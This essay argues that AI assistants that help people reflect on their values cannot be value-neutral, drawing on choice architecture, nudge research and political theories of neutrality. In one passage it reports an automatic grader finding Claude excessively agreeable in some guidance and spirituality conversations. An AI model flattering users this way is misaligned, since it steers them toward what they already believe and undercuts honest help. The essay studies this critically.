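# Can an AI That Helps People Reflect on Their Values Be Neutral? The Argument from Choice Architecture

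## The argument in four premises

A reflection assistant is an AI system that a person uses to think through what they value or what they ought to do. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude act as reflection assistants whenever someone brings them a moral question, and philosophers have proposed systems designed only for this purpose. The people who build or propose these assistants often want them to be neutral, which roughly means helping users reach their own conclusions without favouring any. According to the argument from choice architecture, this is impossible because an assistant must choose which questions to raise, which facts to mention, in what order, and when to stop, and those choices reflect values.

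Suppose a user writes that she has been wondering whether to keep eating meat and would like help deciding. She eats it most days and has no firm view.

In one version of the conversation, the assistant begins by asking what she knows about how farms raise the animals she eats, and she says she knows little. It explains that much supermarket chicken and pork comes from animals that spent their lives crowded together indoors, and that there is good evidence that chickens and pigs feel pain. It asks whether she would be comfortable if somebody kept a dog that way. She says no, and when the assistant asks what makes the dog different, she cannot find an answer that satisfies her. It then asks which meats she would miss least, and she decides on chicken and bacon. The assistant offers a few recipes and the conversation ends.

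In the other version, the assistant begins by asking whom she eats with. She says she eats with her parents on Sundays, and that everybody comes for her mother's roast. The assistant asks how her mother would react if she stopped eating it, and she says she thinks her mother would take it badly. The assistant mentions that a vegetarian diet can be healthy with some planning, that lentils and beans cost less than most meat, and that ready-made substitutes often cost more. She says she has little time to cook. The assistant asks what change she could keep up, and the conversation ends with her settling on one dinner a week without meat and otherwise eating as before.

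Both conversations are polite, everything the assistant tells her is accurate, and it never tells her what to do. She still ends up in two different places. The questions differed, and so did the facts: the price of lentils never came up in the conversation about farms, nor the crowded barn in the conversation about Sunday lunch. The order mattered too. Had the talk of family come first and the farms afterwards, she might have weighed the animals against her mother's feelings instead of treating them as the heart of the matter. Then there is the stopping point. One more question after she gave up chicken, about what she would say to her mother on Sunday, might have undone the decision. (Nobody has run these conversations, of course, and a real user might have come out of both with the same view.)

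Most of these choices reached her as defaults, which are what happens, or what an assistant says, when nobody asks for anything else. She could have brought up slaughterhouses in the conversation about her family, but it did not occur to her, so the opening question settled the subject. Both conversations steered her, meaning that they made one conclusion more likely than another, whether or not anyone intended it. A salesman steers deliberately, but an assistant also steers users on the question of meat even if its designers never considered it.

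A user can be steered in this sense and be perfectly happy with the result. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, has coding rules for telling distorted value judgements from healthy ones. Under those rules, a change of mind counts as genuine moral learning if the user has reflected on the new view and feels that it authentically represents her values. The woman who gave up chicken and the woman who kept the roast would probably both pass that test. The rules are meant to identify people who take on values that are not their own, and they would not distinguish between the two conversations.

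### Four premises and a conclusion

1. Selection: an assistant that helps at all must select questions, facts, an order and a stopping point.
2. Influence: different selections lead the same person to different conclusions.
3. No baseline: no selection, including silence or chance, is free of such influence.
4. Standard: settling on one selection relies on a standard of what matters that some value systems reject.

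Conclusion: no reflection assistant is value-neutral.

The first three premises together imply that every assistant steers its users. Steering alone would not make an assistant partisan, since it might steer by a rule nobody could object to, such as correcting a user's arithmetic. The fourth premise is meant to rule out this possibility.

One coherent description of an assistant that gives real help while selecting nothing would refute the first premise (selection). An assistant that does exactly what the user specifies is a possible candidate, but it requires the user to know already how she wants to think the matter through, and few do. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an AI whom to vote for. Such a person may have weak views about both the candidates and how to choose among them, and would be content with many different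 kinds of answer.

The second premise (influence) is an empirical claim about people. Researchers could test it by giving randomly chosen groups different but equally accurate selections on the same question and comparing where they end up. If the groups agreed, or differed at first but converged within a few weeks, the premise would fail for that question. Records of ordinary use cannot settle this, because transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, as Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, acknowledges in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Experiments in deliberate persuasion do not quite settle it either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues shifted the moral judgements of 53 participants for at least two weeks, but with a chatbot they had instructed to do so. The premise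 requires only that a fair number of undecided people be influenced. Someone who has been a vegan for twenty years would leave both conversations a vegan.

To refute the third premise (no baseline), one would have to find a selection that could reasonably serve as the zero point for measuring steering. The obvious candidates are saying nothing, choosing at random, and leaving the user with whatever she would have concluded alone. Whether any of them works is partly a factual question about how silence affects people. A user who closes the chat window goes back to a family, a supermarket and a habit that all make her more likely to eat meat. But the question is also partly conceptual. One serious reply, which no experiment could answer, is that those influences belong to her life in a way that the assistant's do not, so the conclusion she would have reached without help has a special standing.

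The fourth premise (standard) would be false if there were a rule for choosing what to raise that all the competing value systems could accept. Perhaps "raise whatever the user already cares about" or "give each side equal room" is such a rule. But people disagree about what better moral thinking is. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) point out that one person takes moral improvement to mean more compassion and another takes it to mean more devotion to family, which is similar to the difference between the two conversations about meat. Someone who thinks animals have no moral standing will find the crowded barn irrelevant, and someone who thinks farming them is a grave wrong will find the price of lentils irrelevant. A usable rule has to be acceptable to both. The strength of the premise also depends on which value systems count. If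 an objection from any value system is enough, the premise is nearly trivial, because somebody rejects almost everything, and the conclusion is correspondingly weak. If only reasonable value systems count, someone has to decide which ones are reasonable.

### Where the argument comes from

The central idea comes from Thaler and Sunstein's *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), which argues from the case of a cafeteria director. She has to put the food in some order, so she will influence what people eat whatever she does. Thaler and Sunstein later used the term "choice architect" for anyone responsible for organizing the context in which other people make decisions, whether or not they realize it. Choice architecture is the arranging of such contexts. *The Cafeteria*, an excerpt from their book *Nudge* published by Thrive Global, also counts as choice architects a doctor who describes the available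 treatments to a patient and a parent who describes possible schooling to a child. A reflection assistant is in much the same position as the doctor, except that it talks to millions of people.

Philosophers, meanwhile, were proposing moral advisers that differed in how much they left to the user. At one extreme, a machine would make the moral decisions and people would carry them out. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, describe and reject this scheme, partly because people disagree about which ethical theory the machine should follow. Milder versions give a verdict but start from the user's own values. In a proposal by Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, the user ranks values from a list and the system recommends whatever fits the ranking. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, modelled their adviser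 on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", a disinterested, dispassionate and consistent judge, but theirs would also take the user's principles into account. A Catholic, for instance, could pick a version that stays within limits set by Catholic moral experts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, proposed a method for building human morality into AI, with the allocation of donated kidneys as their test case.

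Lara and Deckers wanted an assistant that mostly asks questions. In their Socratic design, the user always proposes the first answer to her own problem. The assistant then checks her factual premises, looks for unclear concepts and gaps in her logic, and tells her about the main theoretical positions on the issue. It also warns her when her view is far from common sense or when she has slept too little to think well. Lara and Deckers hold that such a system would not commit its users to any ethical perspective fixed in advance. Jon Rueda, a philosopher who has written in favour of the idea, told Nautilus in *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023) that the assistant "won't tell you what is good or wrong", though he also worried that AI could nudge people towards certain kinds of behaviour. Later research has turned to existing language models. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) evaluates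 them as moral assistants, and *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) looks for the best role for them to play.

An adviser that gives verdicts has a visible standard, the ranking or the panel of experts, and a user who dislikes that standard can go elsewhere. The Socratic assistant is the harder case because it seems to have no standard. Both conversations about meat come fairly close to the Socratic pattern, with mostly questions, a few true facts and no verdict.

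O'Neill and colleagues brought the two lines of thought together. In their example, Flora is at a restaurant with friends who have been arguing about animals and the climate, and she cannot decide between roast beef, factory-farmed chicken, salmon and vegan quinoa. An assistant could give her the arguments for each diet. When she visits her grandmother, who has lovingly grilled a chicken, it could remind her to think about how her grandmother will feel if she refuses. O'Neill and colleagues point out that any such assistant has to present options and information in some order and format, which affects how people reason, so the designers' values will influence users in ways that no user could fully reconstruct. However, they are mainly concerned with people who have settled core values and want help applying them. They worry that the assistant will serve those values badly without the user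 noticing. The woman deciding about meat is in a worse position, because she is partly unsure what her values are and so has less to check the assistant against.

### Why it matters more as assistants improve

This question had little practical importance while the assistants were hypothetical. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), about half of American adults reported using AI chatbots by June 2026, and roughly one in four used them daily. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April of that year and kept one per user. About 6% of the remaining 639,000 were requests for personal guidance, such as messages starting with "Should I…?". Three quarters of these concerned health, work, relationships or money. Ethics and spirituality were separate and much smaller categories, so a user who asks outright about the morality of meat is not typical, at least among users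 of Claude. An automatic grader also found Claude excessively agreeable in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 38% of those about spirituality. Excessive agreement also steers users, towards what they already believed.

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, voters were asking AI to research their ballots and even to help them decide, as Javaid reported in *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). One of the voters in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but when she asked for well-regarded progressive groups and strategic options, it advised her to back the incumbent mayor over a challenger from the city council. Anthropic says it aims to give answers that help people "reach their own conclusions rather than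 steer them toward a particular viewpoint". Yet the political scientist Yamil Velez cautioned in the same article, which the New York Times first published, that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. This selection of facts would favour some candidates over others even if nobody at an AI company intended it.

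More capable assistants are likely to have more of this influence. David Rand, who studies AI and political persuasion at Cornell University, attributed the persuasiveness of language models to the facts or factual claims they supply and to their clear explanations. Users want these same things from help with a hard question.

MacAskill and Davidson make the broadest case for taking the matter seriously. By an AI's character they mean the stable dispositions that shape how it behaves in ethically significant situations, and they expect AI systems to become involved in almost all of the world's most important decisions. Character affects moral reflection through ordinary behaviour, such as how the system frames options and whether it shares information. The effect of one conversation may be modest, but the combined effect of hundreds of millions could be enormous.

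MacAskill and Davidson think the most important objection is that designers' choices will have little effect in the end, because companies whose assistants annoy people will lose customers to competitors, and users can instruct an assistant to behave differently anyway. They accept that these pressures narrow the range of choices but think they leave a good deal of room. Users who have no settled way of reflecting will not demand one, and mild irritation at being encouraged to examine their values is no reason to switch products. Early choices may also last, because people's ethical views, and their views on how to reflect, will be shaped by the AIs they talk to and by other people who have talked to them. The argument depends on the size of the audience and on how loose the commercial constraints are. The essay has no measurements to support it, and its view of the constraints is a reasonable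 guess.

One of their scenarios illustrates the fourth premise. A church encourages its members to use an assistant instructed to help them keep the faith. In one version, the assistant takes the church's worldview for granted, never presents another, and helps users cut off friends who disagree. In the other, it helps members understand their religion and live by it, but acknowledges tensions in the teachings and keeps presenting alternatives. MacAskill and Davidson claim only that the difference matters a great deal. Most readers will prefer the second assistant, but a believer who regards doubt as a temptation may not, and whoever writes the default has to decide whether that believer is right.

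## What it could mean for an assistant to be neutral

Whoever writes the default for that church's assistant might hope to avoid judging the believer's view of doubt by making the assistant neutral. Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s about a similar question, whether a state can avoid taking sides between its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their views of what makes a life worth living. They have found that "neutral" has several meanings, and that something can be neutral in one sense but not in another. Their results apply to assistants with one important change, because a state mostly affects how easily people can live by the views they have, while a reflection assistant affects which views they come to have.

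### Aim, effect and procedure

An assistant has a neutral aim if the people who design and run it do not intend it to favour any of the competing views. The American philosopher John Rawls required this of the state. He wrote that institutions and policies "are not to be designed to favor any comprehensive doctrine" (quoted in Rudisill, *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*). A comprehensive doctrine is a person's general outlook on life and on right and wrong. The assistant that opened with farms could meet this requirement if its designers simply thought farms were a sensible place to start. Outsiders would have trouble checking because, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intentions. A company that learned its opening question put people off meat, and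 kept the question anyway, could still say that it foresaw the effect but did not intend it.

Neutral effect is much more demanding, because it means leaving people no more and no less likely to adopt any of the competing views. Rawls gave it up as impracticable. According to Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, he thought that institutions such as schools inevitably make the social climate favour some ways of life, and that trying to counteract this is futile. Even the freedoms that liberals care about most affect ways of life unequally. Patten observes in *Liberal Neutrality* that boring and unpopular ways of life do worse under freedom than they would in a society that locked people into them, and that liberals do not think anyone deserves compensation for this.

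A neutral procedure follows rules that can be justified without assuming any of the competing views. *Perfectionism for Neutralists* (Lowry, 2011) gives a test for state policies. A policy passes if the reasons for it are still good enough without any support from controversial claims about the meaning of life, ultimate human nature or our relationship to reality as a whole. According to Lowry, most prominent defenders of neutrality have this sense in mind. A rule against inventing statistics would pass, since a vegan and a cattle farmer both have reason to want it, whatever their views on raising cattle.

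Such a rule still serves a value, in this case honesty. Rawls allowed for this by counting a procedure as neutral if it rests on no values or on values that everyone affected shares. Rudisill thinks Rawls's own theory of justice meets the second condition, though others read Rawls as claiming only that its aim is neutral.

An assistant can also be neutral in tone. One prompt in the study by Teng and colleagues told a chatbot to be "respectful, neutral, calm, and concise", to avoid taking sides, and to end each round with a question. It also told the chatbot to add new perspectives and information, but did not specify which. A chatbot could follow all of these instructions and still move everyone it talked to in the same direction.

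### Raz and the missing baseline

The philosopher Joseph Raz used "neutral" more strictly than Rawls. For Raz, as quoted in Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), a party is neutral between others if it could affect the outcome, "helps or hinders them to an equal degree", and does so because it sees reason to keep its effect equal. This definition requires both a neutral aim and a neutral effect. Raz also distinguished neutrality about a person's chances of living by the ideal she already has from neutrality about her chances of adopting one ideal rather than another. His critic Wojciech Sadurski replied that liberals need only the first. That may be a good answer for states, but it does not help the designer of a reflection assistant, whose users are deciding which ideals to adopt.

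Raz argued that neutrality of this kind is an illusion. His example was Uruguay during the war between Somalia and Ethiopia, when it had no dealings with either country. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something useful to both armies that only one of them lacked. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay was not neutral until it started sending supplies to the army that was short. On the ordinary understanding, sending them would have broken its neutrality. Raz concluded that a judgement of neutrality always depends on a baseline, and that there are always several baselines with no rational grounds for preferring one. An assistant that never mentions crowded barns has the same problem. Its silence changes nothing compared with what the user would have decided alone, but it makes her more likely to choose the Sunday roast than she would be if she knew about the barns.

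Sadurski thought rational expectations could set the baseline, since both countries went to war with reasonable beliefs about who would supply them. By the same reasoning, an assistant would be neutral if it told users what they could reasonably expect to hear. Iwasa replies that reasonable expectations vary with people's assumptions. This seems right, especially for moral conversation, where a churchgoer and a philosophy student may expect quite different things.

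Raz also distinguished narrow from comprehensive neutrality. A narrowly neutral country helps both sides equally only with things they want because of the war, such as weapons. A comprehensively neutral one helps them equally with everything that bears on the war, including food. Raz thought that conflicts between conceptions of the good were comprehensive, because people draw on their whole lives to pursue those conceptions. Suppose an assistant helps equally with the arguments for and against eating meat, but plans the user's dinners around chicken unless she objects. It is narrowly but not comprehensively neutral, because its dinner plans make it easier for her to eat meat than to avoid it.

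Iwasa also argues from arithmetic. If two citizens want −4 and 6 units of some good, a state that supplies 1 is neutral, since 1 is five away from each. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, supplying 1 favours her, and no other number is equally far from all three. Iwasa notes that the state could approximate neutrality by supplying 1,000, which nobody wants, though the distances (1,004, 994 and 999) are nearly equal only in proportion. Similarly, one dinner a week without meat looks like a fair midpoint between the vegan and the daily meat-eater, but it favours anyone who believes in exactly that. The argument is weaker when applied to moral outlooks, because they differ along many dimensions, and with enough dimensions a point equally far from three views can exist. That point would still be a position, possibly one that nobody holds.

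Raz also wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues base their proposals for AI on that remark. Iwasa, however, takes Raz to deny that neutrality can even be approximated. The two readings are compatible if a policy can be more or less neutral relative to a given baseline but no baseline is the right one.

### Equal treatment as a fourth sense

Patten thinks that requiring neutral effects permits almost nothing, while requiring only neutral aims permits too much. For example, legislators might establish a church because they expect it to strengthen the state's authority, with no opinion about whether its teachings are true. Their aim would be neutral, but an established church is about the clearest departure from neutrality there is.

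Patten therefore judges neutrality by the policy itself, rather than by its intention or effects. A state treats rival conceptions of the good neutrally when its policies accommodate them equally. A town that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket equally, even if too few people want to play cricket to make up a game. A state that taxes the goods of one way of life at 15% and those of another at 25% treats the two unequally, even if the difference changes nobody's behaviour. On this view, an assistant would be neutral if it gave each side's case the same amount of help, whatever the user concluded.

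Patten acknowledges that the idea needs a way to measure what each side receives without simply measuring results. Money and access to a field are easy to measure, but in a conversation it is unclear what to count, since one sentence about a crowded barn may influence a listener more than a page about the price of lentils.

A state can treat people equally by staying out of moral questions, by providing things that are useful on almost any view, such as fire services, or by helping each group in its own way. An assistant could similarly decline moral questions, give only help that anyone might want, such as explaining terms, or help the vegan be a better vegan and the hunter a better hunter.

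Equal treatment may not be enough. Raz used an example of Alan Montefiore's in which two children each ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. The older one will win if the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Raz concluded that neutrality and fairness are different things. Patten concedes that anyone who thinks fairness requires equal success will reject neutral treatment, and says that it depends on the view that justice concerns the resources people have rather than how well they do with them.

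Patten's case for neutrality rests on the value of self-determination, by which Patten means being able to pursue the conception of the good one actually holds, and Patten does not claim that this case is itself neutral. Other values can therefore sometimes outweigh neutrality, and views that would deny self-determination to other people have no claim to neutral treatment. Relatedly, the reference entry *Neutrality, Political* states that it is indeterminate whether the principle requires neutral reasons or equal impact until someone names the values that justify neutrality.

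### What neutrality is not

An accurate answer is easy to mistake for a neutral one. Fisher and colleagues imagine a model that is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and gives the current share, 30%. The figure is accurate, but a reader may well take it as an endorsement of that share.

Objectivity means judging by the evidence, regardless of what one would like to be true. An assistant could weigh the evidence carefully, conclude that factory farming is wrong and tell the user so. It might be objective, but it would have taken a side.

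Impartiality between persons means giving everyone's interests equal weight. An assistant that told a user her mother's disappointment mattered no more than a stranger's would be impartial in this sense, but it would contradict everyone who thinks family comes first.

Avoiding manipulation does not make an assistant neutral either. An assistant that said it was made by vegans and then argued openly for veganism would not be manipulating anybody. The coding rules in *Who's in Charge?* also treat it as healthy when an AI helps someone articulate values she already held. If an assistant did this for users who loved animals but never for users who loved their family's cooking, every conversation would still pass under those rules.

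### Lara's neutral Socrates

Francisco Lara, who proposed the Socratic assistant with Jan Deckers, later made neutrality one of its defining features. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, calls the assistant SocrAI and defends it by appeal to autonomy. A person holds her values autonomously if she identifies with them after some rational consideration and has the resolve to act on them. Lara thinks the rival technologies leave her too passive. Drugs that make people more altruistic and nudges that exploit mental shortcuts both bypass reasoning. An adviser that applies the user's own ranking of values gives her a finished answer, and she will probably defer to it without reconsidering the ranking.

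Like the earlier design, SocrAI questions the user's answers for logic, conceptual precision and factual accuracy until she can do this herself. Lara calls these standards procedural and wants the system to contain no substantive values. The 2021 paper adds cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what somebody else thinks and feels, and suggests practising it in virtual reality. Lara leaves out compassion because wanting to help would be a substantive value. To keep emotion from swaying the user, SocrAI has no human or animal form and does not imitate her moods. The user can also interrupt it at any point to ask where its data come from and why she should trust them.

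The proposal that an assistant hold people only to consistency, precision and factual support has much in its favor. People on every side of the argument about meat object when an opponent contradicts himself or gets a fact wrong, so these standards seem to be shared. They do not mention animals, families or God, and nobody could tell from them which way a conversation about meat would go. Somebody who asks for help with her reasoning can hardly complain about being held to consistency. Lara also answers the worry that an assistant without substantive values would only turn people into better sophists, by arguing that the standards rule out many widely accepted moral positions. Since several incompatible positions would survive, the assistant should present as many of them as possible.

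That answer implies that SocrAI's effects are not neutral, because a procedure that eliminates widely accepted positions makes people less likely to hold them. SocrAI's claim to neutrality therefore depends on whether its procedure is neutral.

Consistency is probably neutral if it only means not asserting and denying the same thing. But a Socratic questioner usually needs the stronger principle that like cases should be treated alike, and somebody has to decide which cases are alike. A user who says she owes her own mother something she does not owe other people's mothers is not contradicting herself. To fault her, the assistant would have to assume that "she is my mother" is not a relevant difference. Precision raises a similar difficulty for people who put tradition first. They may have learned what honour requires by growing up among people who practised it, yet be unable to define it.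 The same difficulty can arise with factual support, since a user who puts scripture first can accept everything SocrAI tells her about chickens. If she adds that God gave animals to people for food, an assistant that marks this as unsupported has taken a view about what counts as support.

Rudisill takes a harder case from John Stuart Mill, who described a kind of Calvinist for whom self-will is the one great offence and "whatever is not a duty, is a sin". Rudisill uses this figure against Rawls, whose theory treats rationality as a good that all citizens can recognise, because the Calvinist might regard it as a main source of evil. He would have the same complaint about SocrAI, since he is trying not to decide for himself whether to obey. Lara partly concedes this, admitting that the assistant will appeal only to people who to some extent share Socrates' maxim that "an unexamined life is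 not worth living".

Lara also says that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. This is a substantive claim about morality, and people who put loyalty first often reject it. Some of them could accept a version of it, since "everyone may put their own mother first" treats everyone equally, but the assistant would have to be willing to offer it.

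Even if every user accepted the standards, the standards would not determine which of several defects to raise first or which true facts to mention, so SocrAI could have produced either conversation about meat. Lara would also let the system learn that it is sometimes better to let an imprecise argument finish than to correct it at once. Choosing which arguments to let finish is another way of steering.

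The assistant can still be neutral among people who are willing to examine their lives. In Rudisill's account of Mill, the state is similarly neutral among the many ways of living autonomously, because autonomy is the supreme good. Patten's self-determination covers more people, since it protects a person's pursuit of her values whether or not she has examined them.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the user says that eating chicken is fine because chickens feel no pain, and the assistant tells her there is good evidence they do. Its aim is neutral if it would just as readily correct someone who thought no diet with meat could be healthy. Whether its effect is neutral depends on the baseline, because correcting her helps the case against meat and leaving her mistaken helps the case for it. Neutral treatment allows the correction as long as the same rule applies to both sides, even if one side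 makes more mistakes and is corrected more often. Fisher and colleagues warn that the alternative may be to include misinformation for the sake of balance. The rule "correct false claims that the user relies on" also comes close to a neutral procedure, because she presumably wants to base her decision on what is true. It is not quite neutral towards someone who believes only beings with souls can suffer. He will say that evidence about nerves and behaviour cannot show whether chickens suffer, and his disagreement is about reality in the large sense that Lowry's test excludes.

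Suppose a Jain student has started eating meat at university and asks an assistant to help him decide whether to continue. His tradition forbids it, and he regards the rule as not open to question. The assistant could ask him why he accepts the rule, which would probably make him more likely to abandon it, or it could take the rule as given and help him return to keeping it. Designers could choose either approach with a neutral aim, but neither has a neutral effect. Each also rests on a principle that some people reject. Asking him to examine every belief assumes that traditions may not place rules beyond question, while respecting what he regards as settled assumes that they may, which a reformer in his own community might dispute. Neutral treatment would mean helping him within his tradition, as the assistant would help a utilitarian within utilitarianism, but his behaviour makes it unclear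 which conception of the good he now holds. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* recommends Socratic questioning only when a user explicitly asks to explore his values, and otherwise a "Virtue Exemplar" persona meant to elevate users. That would spare the student some unwanted questions, but an assistant meant to elevate people needs some view of what makes a person better.

The last user says she wants help with the decision but does not want to hear about slaughter, because it upsets her. If the assistant complies, she is probably more likely to go on eating meat than she would be after a full discussion. If it refuses, she is less likely to, or she ends the conversation. Neither effect can be called neutral without first choosing a baseline. Complying is compatible with a neutral aim, and with neutral treatment if the assistant would also drop the subject of her mother at her request. The difficulty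 is again whether the procedure is neutral, here between views about meat. Someone who thinks animals have claims on us will object to letting the user decide what to discuss, on the grounds that her discomfort does not cancel those claims. Lara's standards would also count against avoiding the subject, since they include facing the relevant facts. Telling her once that slaughter bears on the decision and then dropping the subject seems a reasonable compromise, though it still gives more weight to her wishes than the animals' defenders would.

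### Which senses the premises threaten

| Sense | Selection | Influence | No baseline | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral aim | Left standing: designers can select without meaning to favour anyone | Left standing: an assistant can steer without anyone intending it | Left standing | Left standing, unless designers choose a standard because of whom it helps |
| Neutral effect | Threatened only in combination with influence | Threatened: different selections produce different conclusions | Threatened most: without a zero point, nobody can say that an effect is nil | Not at issue |
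| Neutral procedure | Left standing: a rule can do the selecting | Left standing: a justified rule may have unequal results | Left standing | Threatened: some value systems reject the standard behind the rule |
| Neutral treatment | Left standing: the assistant can give each side an equal share | Left standing: equal shares may have unequal results | Mostly left standing: it compares what each side receives | Threatened: someone must decide what an equal share is and which views qualify |

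## Whether an assistant could avoid choosing

An assistant's effect can be called neutral only relative to a baseline, and according to the third premise (no baseline), no selection provides one. Thaler and Sunstein used much the same claim to defend nudging against its critics. In *Expanding the Nudge*, Grill (2014) calls this arguably their most important argument and quotes their claim that in many situations there is "no way of avoiding nudging in some direction".

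### The cafeteria and the pension plan

Thaler and Sunstein give the example of Carolyn, who runs food services for a large school system and has noticed that students tend to take whatever catches their eye. She could arrange the food at random, to make the most money, to give students what she thinks is best for them, or to give them what they think is best for themselves. Thaler and Sunstein advise her to choose the layout that leaves students better off by their own judgment. The third premise needs only the claim that every layout has some effect on what students take, and does not depend on this advice.

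Sunstein has repeated the claim for many settings. In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein (2013) italicized "choice architecture is inevitable" because critics so often ignored it, and added that no such architecture is entirely neutral. An official form makes people either opt in or opt out, and either design affects how many take part. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2016) noted that people are more likely to choose a television channel numbered 2 or 3 than one numbered 150 or 200, although switching takes almost no effort.

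The best-known measurement comes from an American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, its employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan themselves. From then on, the company automatically enrolled new employees at 3% of pay unless they opted out. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that 86% of the people hired in the first year of the new rule were saving in the plan after 3 to 15 months in the job. Of the people hired the year before, 37% were saving in it after the same length of time.

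Writers usually say participation rose from 49% to 86%, as in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026). In Madrian and Shea's working paper, 49% is the earlier group's participation rate a year later, when its members had been at the company for 15 to 27 months. The usual comparison therefore understates the effect, because the earlier group had had longer to sign up than the newcomers. The company had also dropped a one-year wait for joining the plan, but Madrian and Shea found that the wait had made almost no difference.

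The default also held back people who would have saved more. Among participants hired under the new rule, 76% were contributing exactly 3%. Among those hired earlier, about a tenth contributed 3%, and the most common rate was 6%. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway at a different rate, but ended up at 3% because that was the default. They suggest two causes, inertia and many employees' belief that the default was advice from the company. Both could affect a conversation about meat. A user may stay on the subject of farms because the assistant began there, and she may also suppose that it began there because farms matter most.

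These effects shrink with time. In a chart from the US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about a quarter of workers whose employer had not enrolled them took part in the retirement plan in the first month, and about 80% did by the twentieth. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, compared about 62,000 employees hired just after nine firms introduced automatic savings policies with about 56,000 hired just before. After accounting for workers who catch up on their own, opt out of automatic increases, leave before earning the employer's contribution, or cash in their savings when they change jobs, the researchers found that the policies raised long-run saving by an average of 0.6% of income. A simple projection from early contributions would have given 2.6%.

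A moral conclusion might fade in the same way when the woman who talked only about Sunday lunch reads about chicken farms elsewhere. That would count against the second premise (influence), but it would not be an example of a selection without influence.

### A dispute about averages

Savings plans are one setting, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average difference of 0.43 standard deviations (d = 0.43) between nudged people and others. But journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got an average of 0.04. A second team reached a similar conclusion in the same journal, in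 *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. More recently, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) applied a correction to climate interventions in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* and also found no remaining average benefit.

Defaults look stronger than most nudges, though the evidence is thin. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates their effect size at d = 0.58, but from only 14 effects and with an uncertainty range of 0.17 to 1.00. Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive for interventions that change the structure of a choice, a category that includes defaults.

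Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the corrected averages are misleading. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction methods assume that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so when most of the positive results lie near zero, the methods imply that many negative results went unpublished. If the true effects are lopsided instead, with many tiny ones and a few large ones, most of those missing results never existed. The paper estimates the average of the positive results alone, after correction, at d = 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. It also reports that the models behind both 2022 critiques imply a wide spread of effects around their near-zero averages.

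The spread of effects matters more to the third premise than the average does. A negative effect in these analyses is one that went against the prediction, and a nudge that backfires still steers people. If half of all cafeteria layouts moved students towards fruit and the other half moved them equally far from it, the average would be zero, but none of the layouts would be neutral. The premise would be much weaker if nearly all the individual effects were negligible, and some of the evidence points that way. New Economics Papers (2025) lists a meta-analysis of earlier meta-analyses in which the corrected average was 0.063, with a typical variation of about 0.13 around it. Some selections may therefore steer people too weakly to matter. Researchers would have to establish this case by case, and most of the studies concern what people eat, buy or save, which may be a poor guide to what they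 conclude about right and wrong.

### What is inevitable and what is not

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, complain that defenders of nudging have treated several claims of inevitability as almost interchangeable. They distinguish four, about paternalism, nudging, choice architecture and the influence of the choice environment.

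Carolyn can easily avoid paternalism, since only two of her four strategies aim at the students' own good. She can also avoid nudging, because a nudge has to be easy to resist, and she could move the desserts somewhere that takes real effort to reach. Choice architecture is avoidable in general too, because it requires someone to arrange a setting knowing how it will affect behaviour, and kitchen staff who put the trays wherever they fit are not doing that. Only influence from the choice environment is inescapable, because food has to be somewhere. Ivanković and Moles think this is true but trivial, and point out that opponents of nudging accept it.

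As stated, the third premise is only the trivial claim. This makes it hard to refute, but it also limits its support for the conclusion that no assistant is value-neutral. Rain on a Sunday might keep the woman away from her mother's roast, but rain has no values, so an assistant's influence has to differ from the weather's to matter morally.

Critics of nudging think influence is different when somebody intends it. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that deliberately shaping people's choices exerts power over them and reduces their control over their own deliberation. Till Grüne-Yanoff, as Grill quotes him, calls nudges manipulative because governments use them "with the intention of affecting people's choices". On this view, a government that leaves choice environments alone is not in a suspect relationship with its citizens, even if their choices are still influenced in other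 ways. Similarly, a designer who makes the assistant open with farms to put people off meat does something to the user that a designer who does so for no particular reason does not. Designers would then have reason to keep their aims neutral, even though the assistant's effects cannot be.

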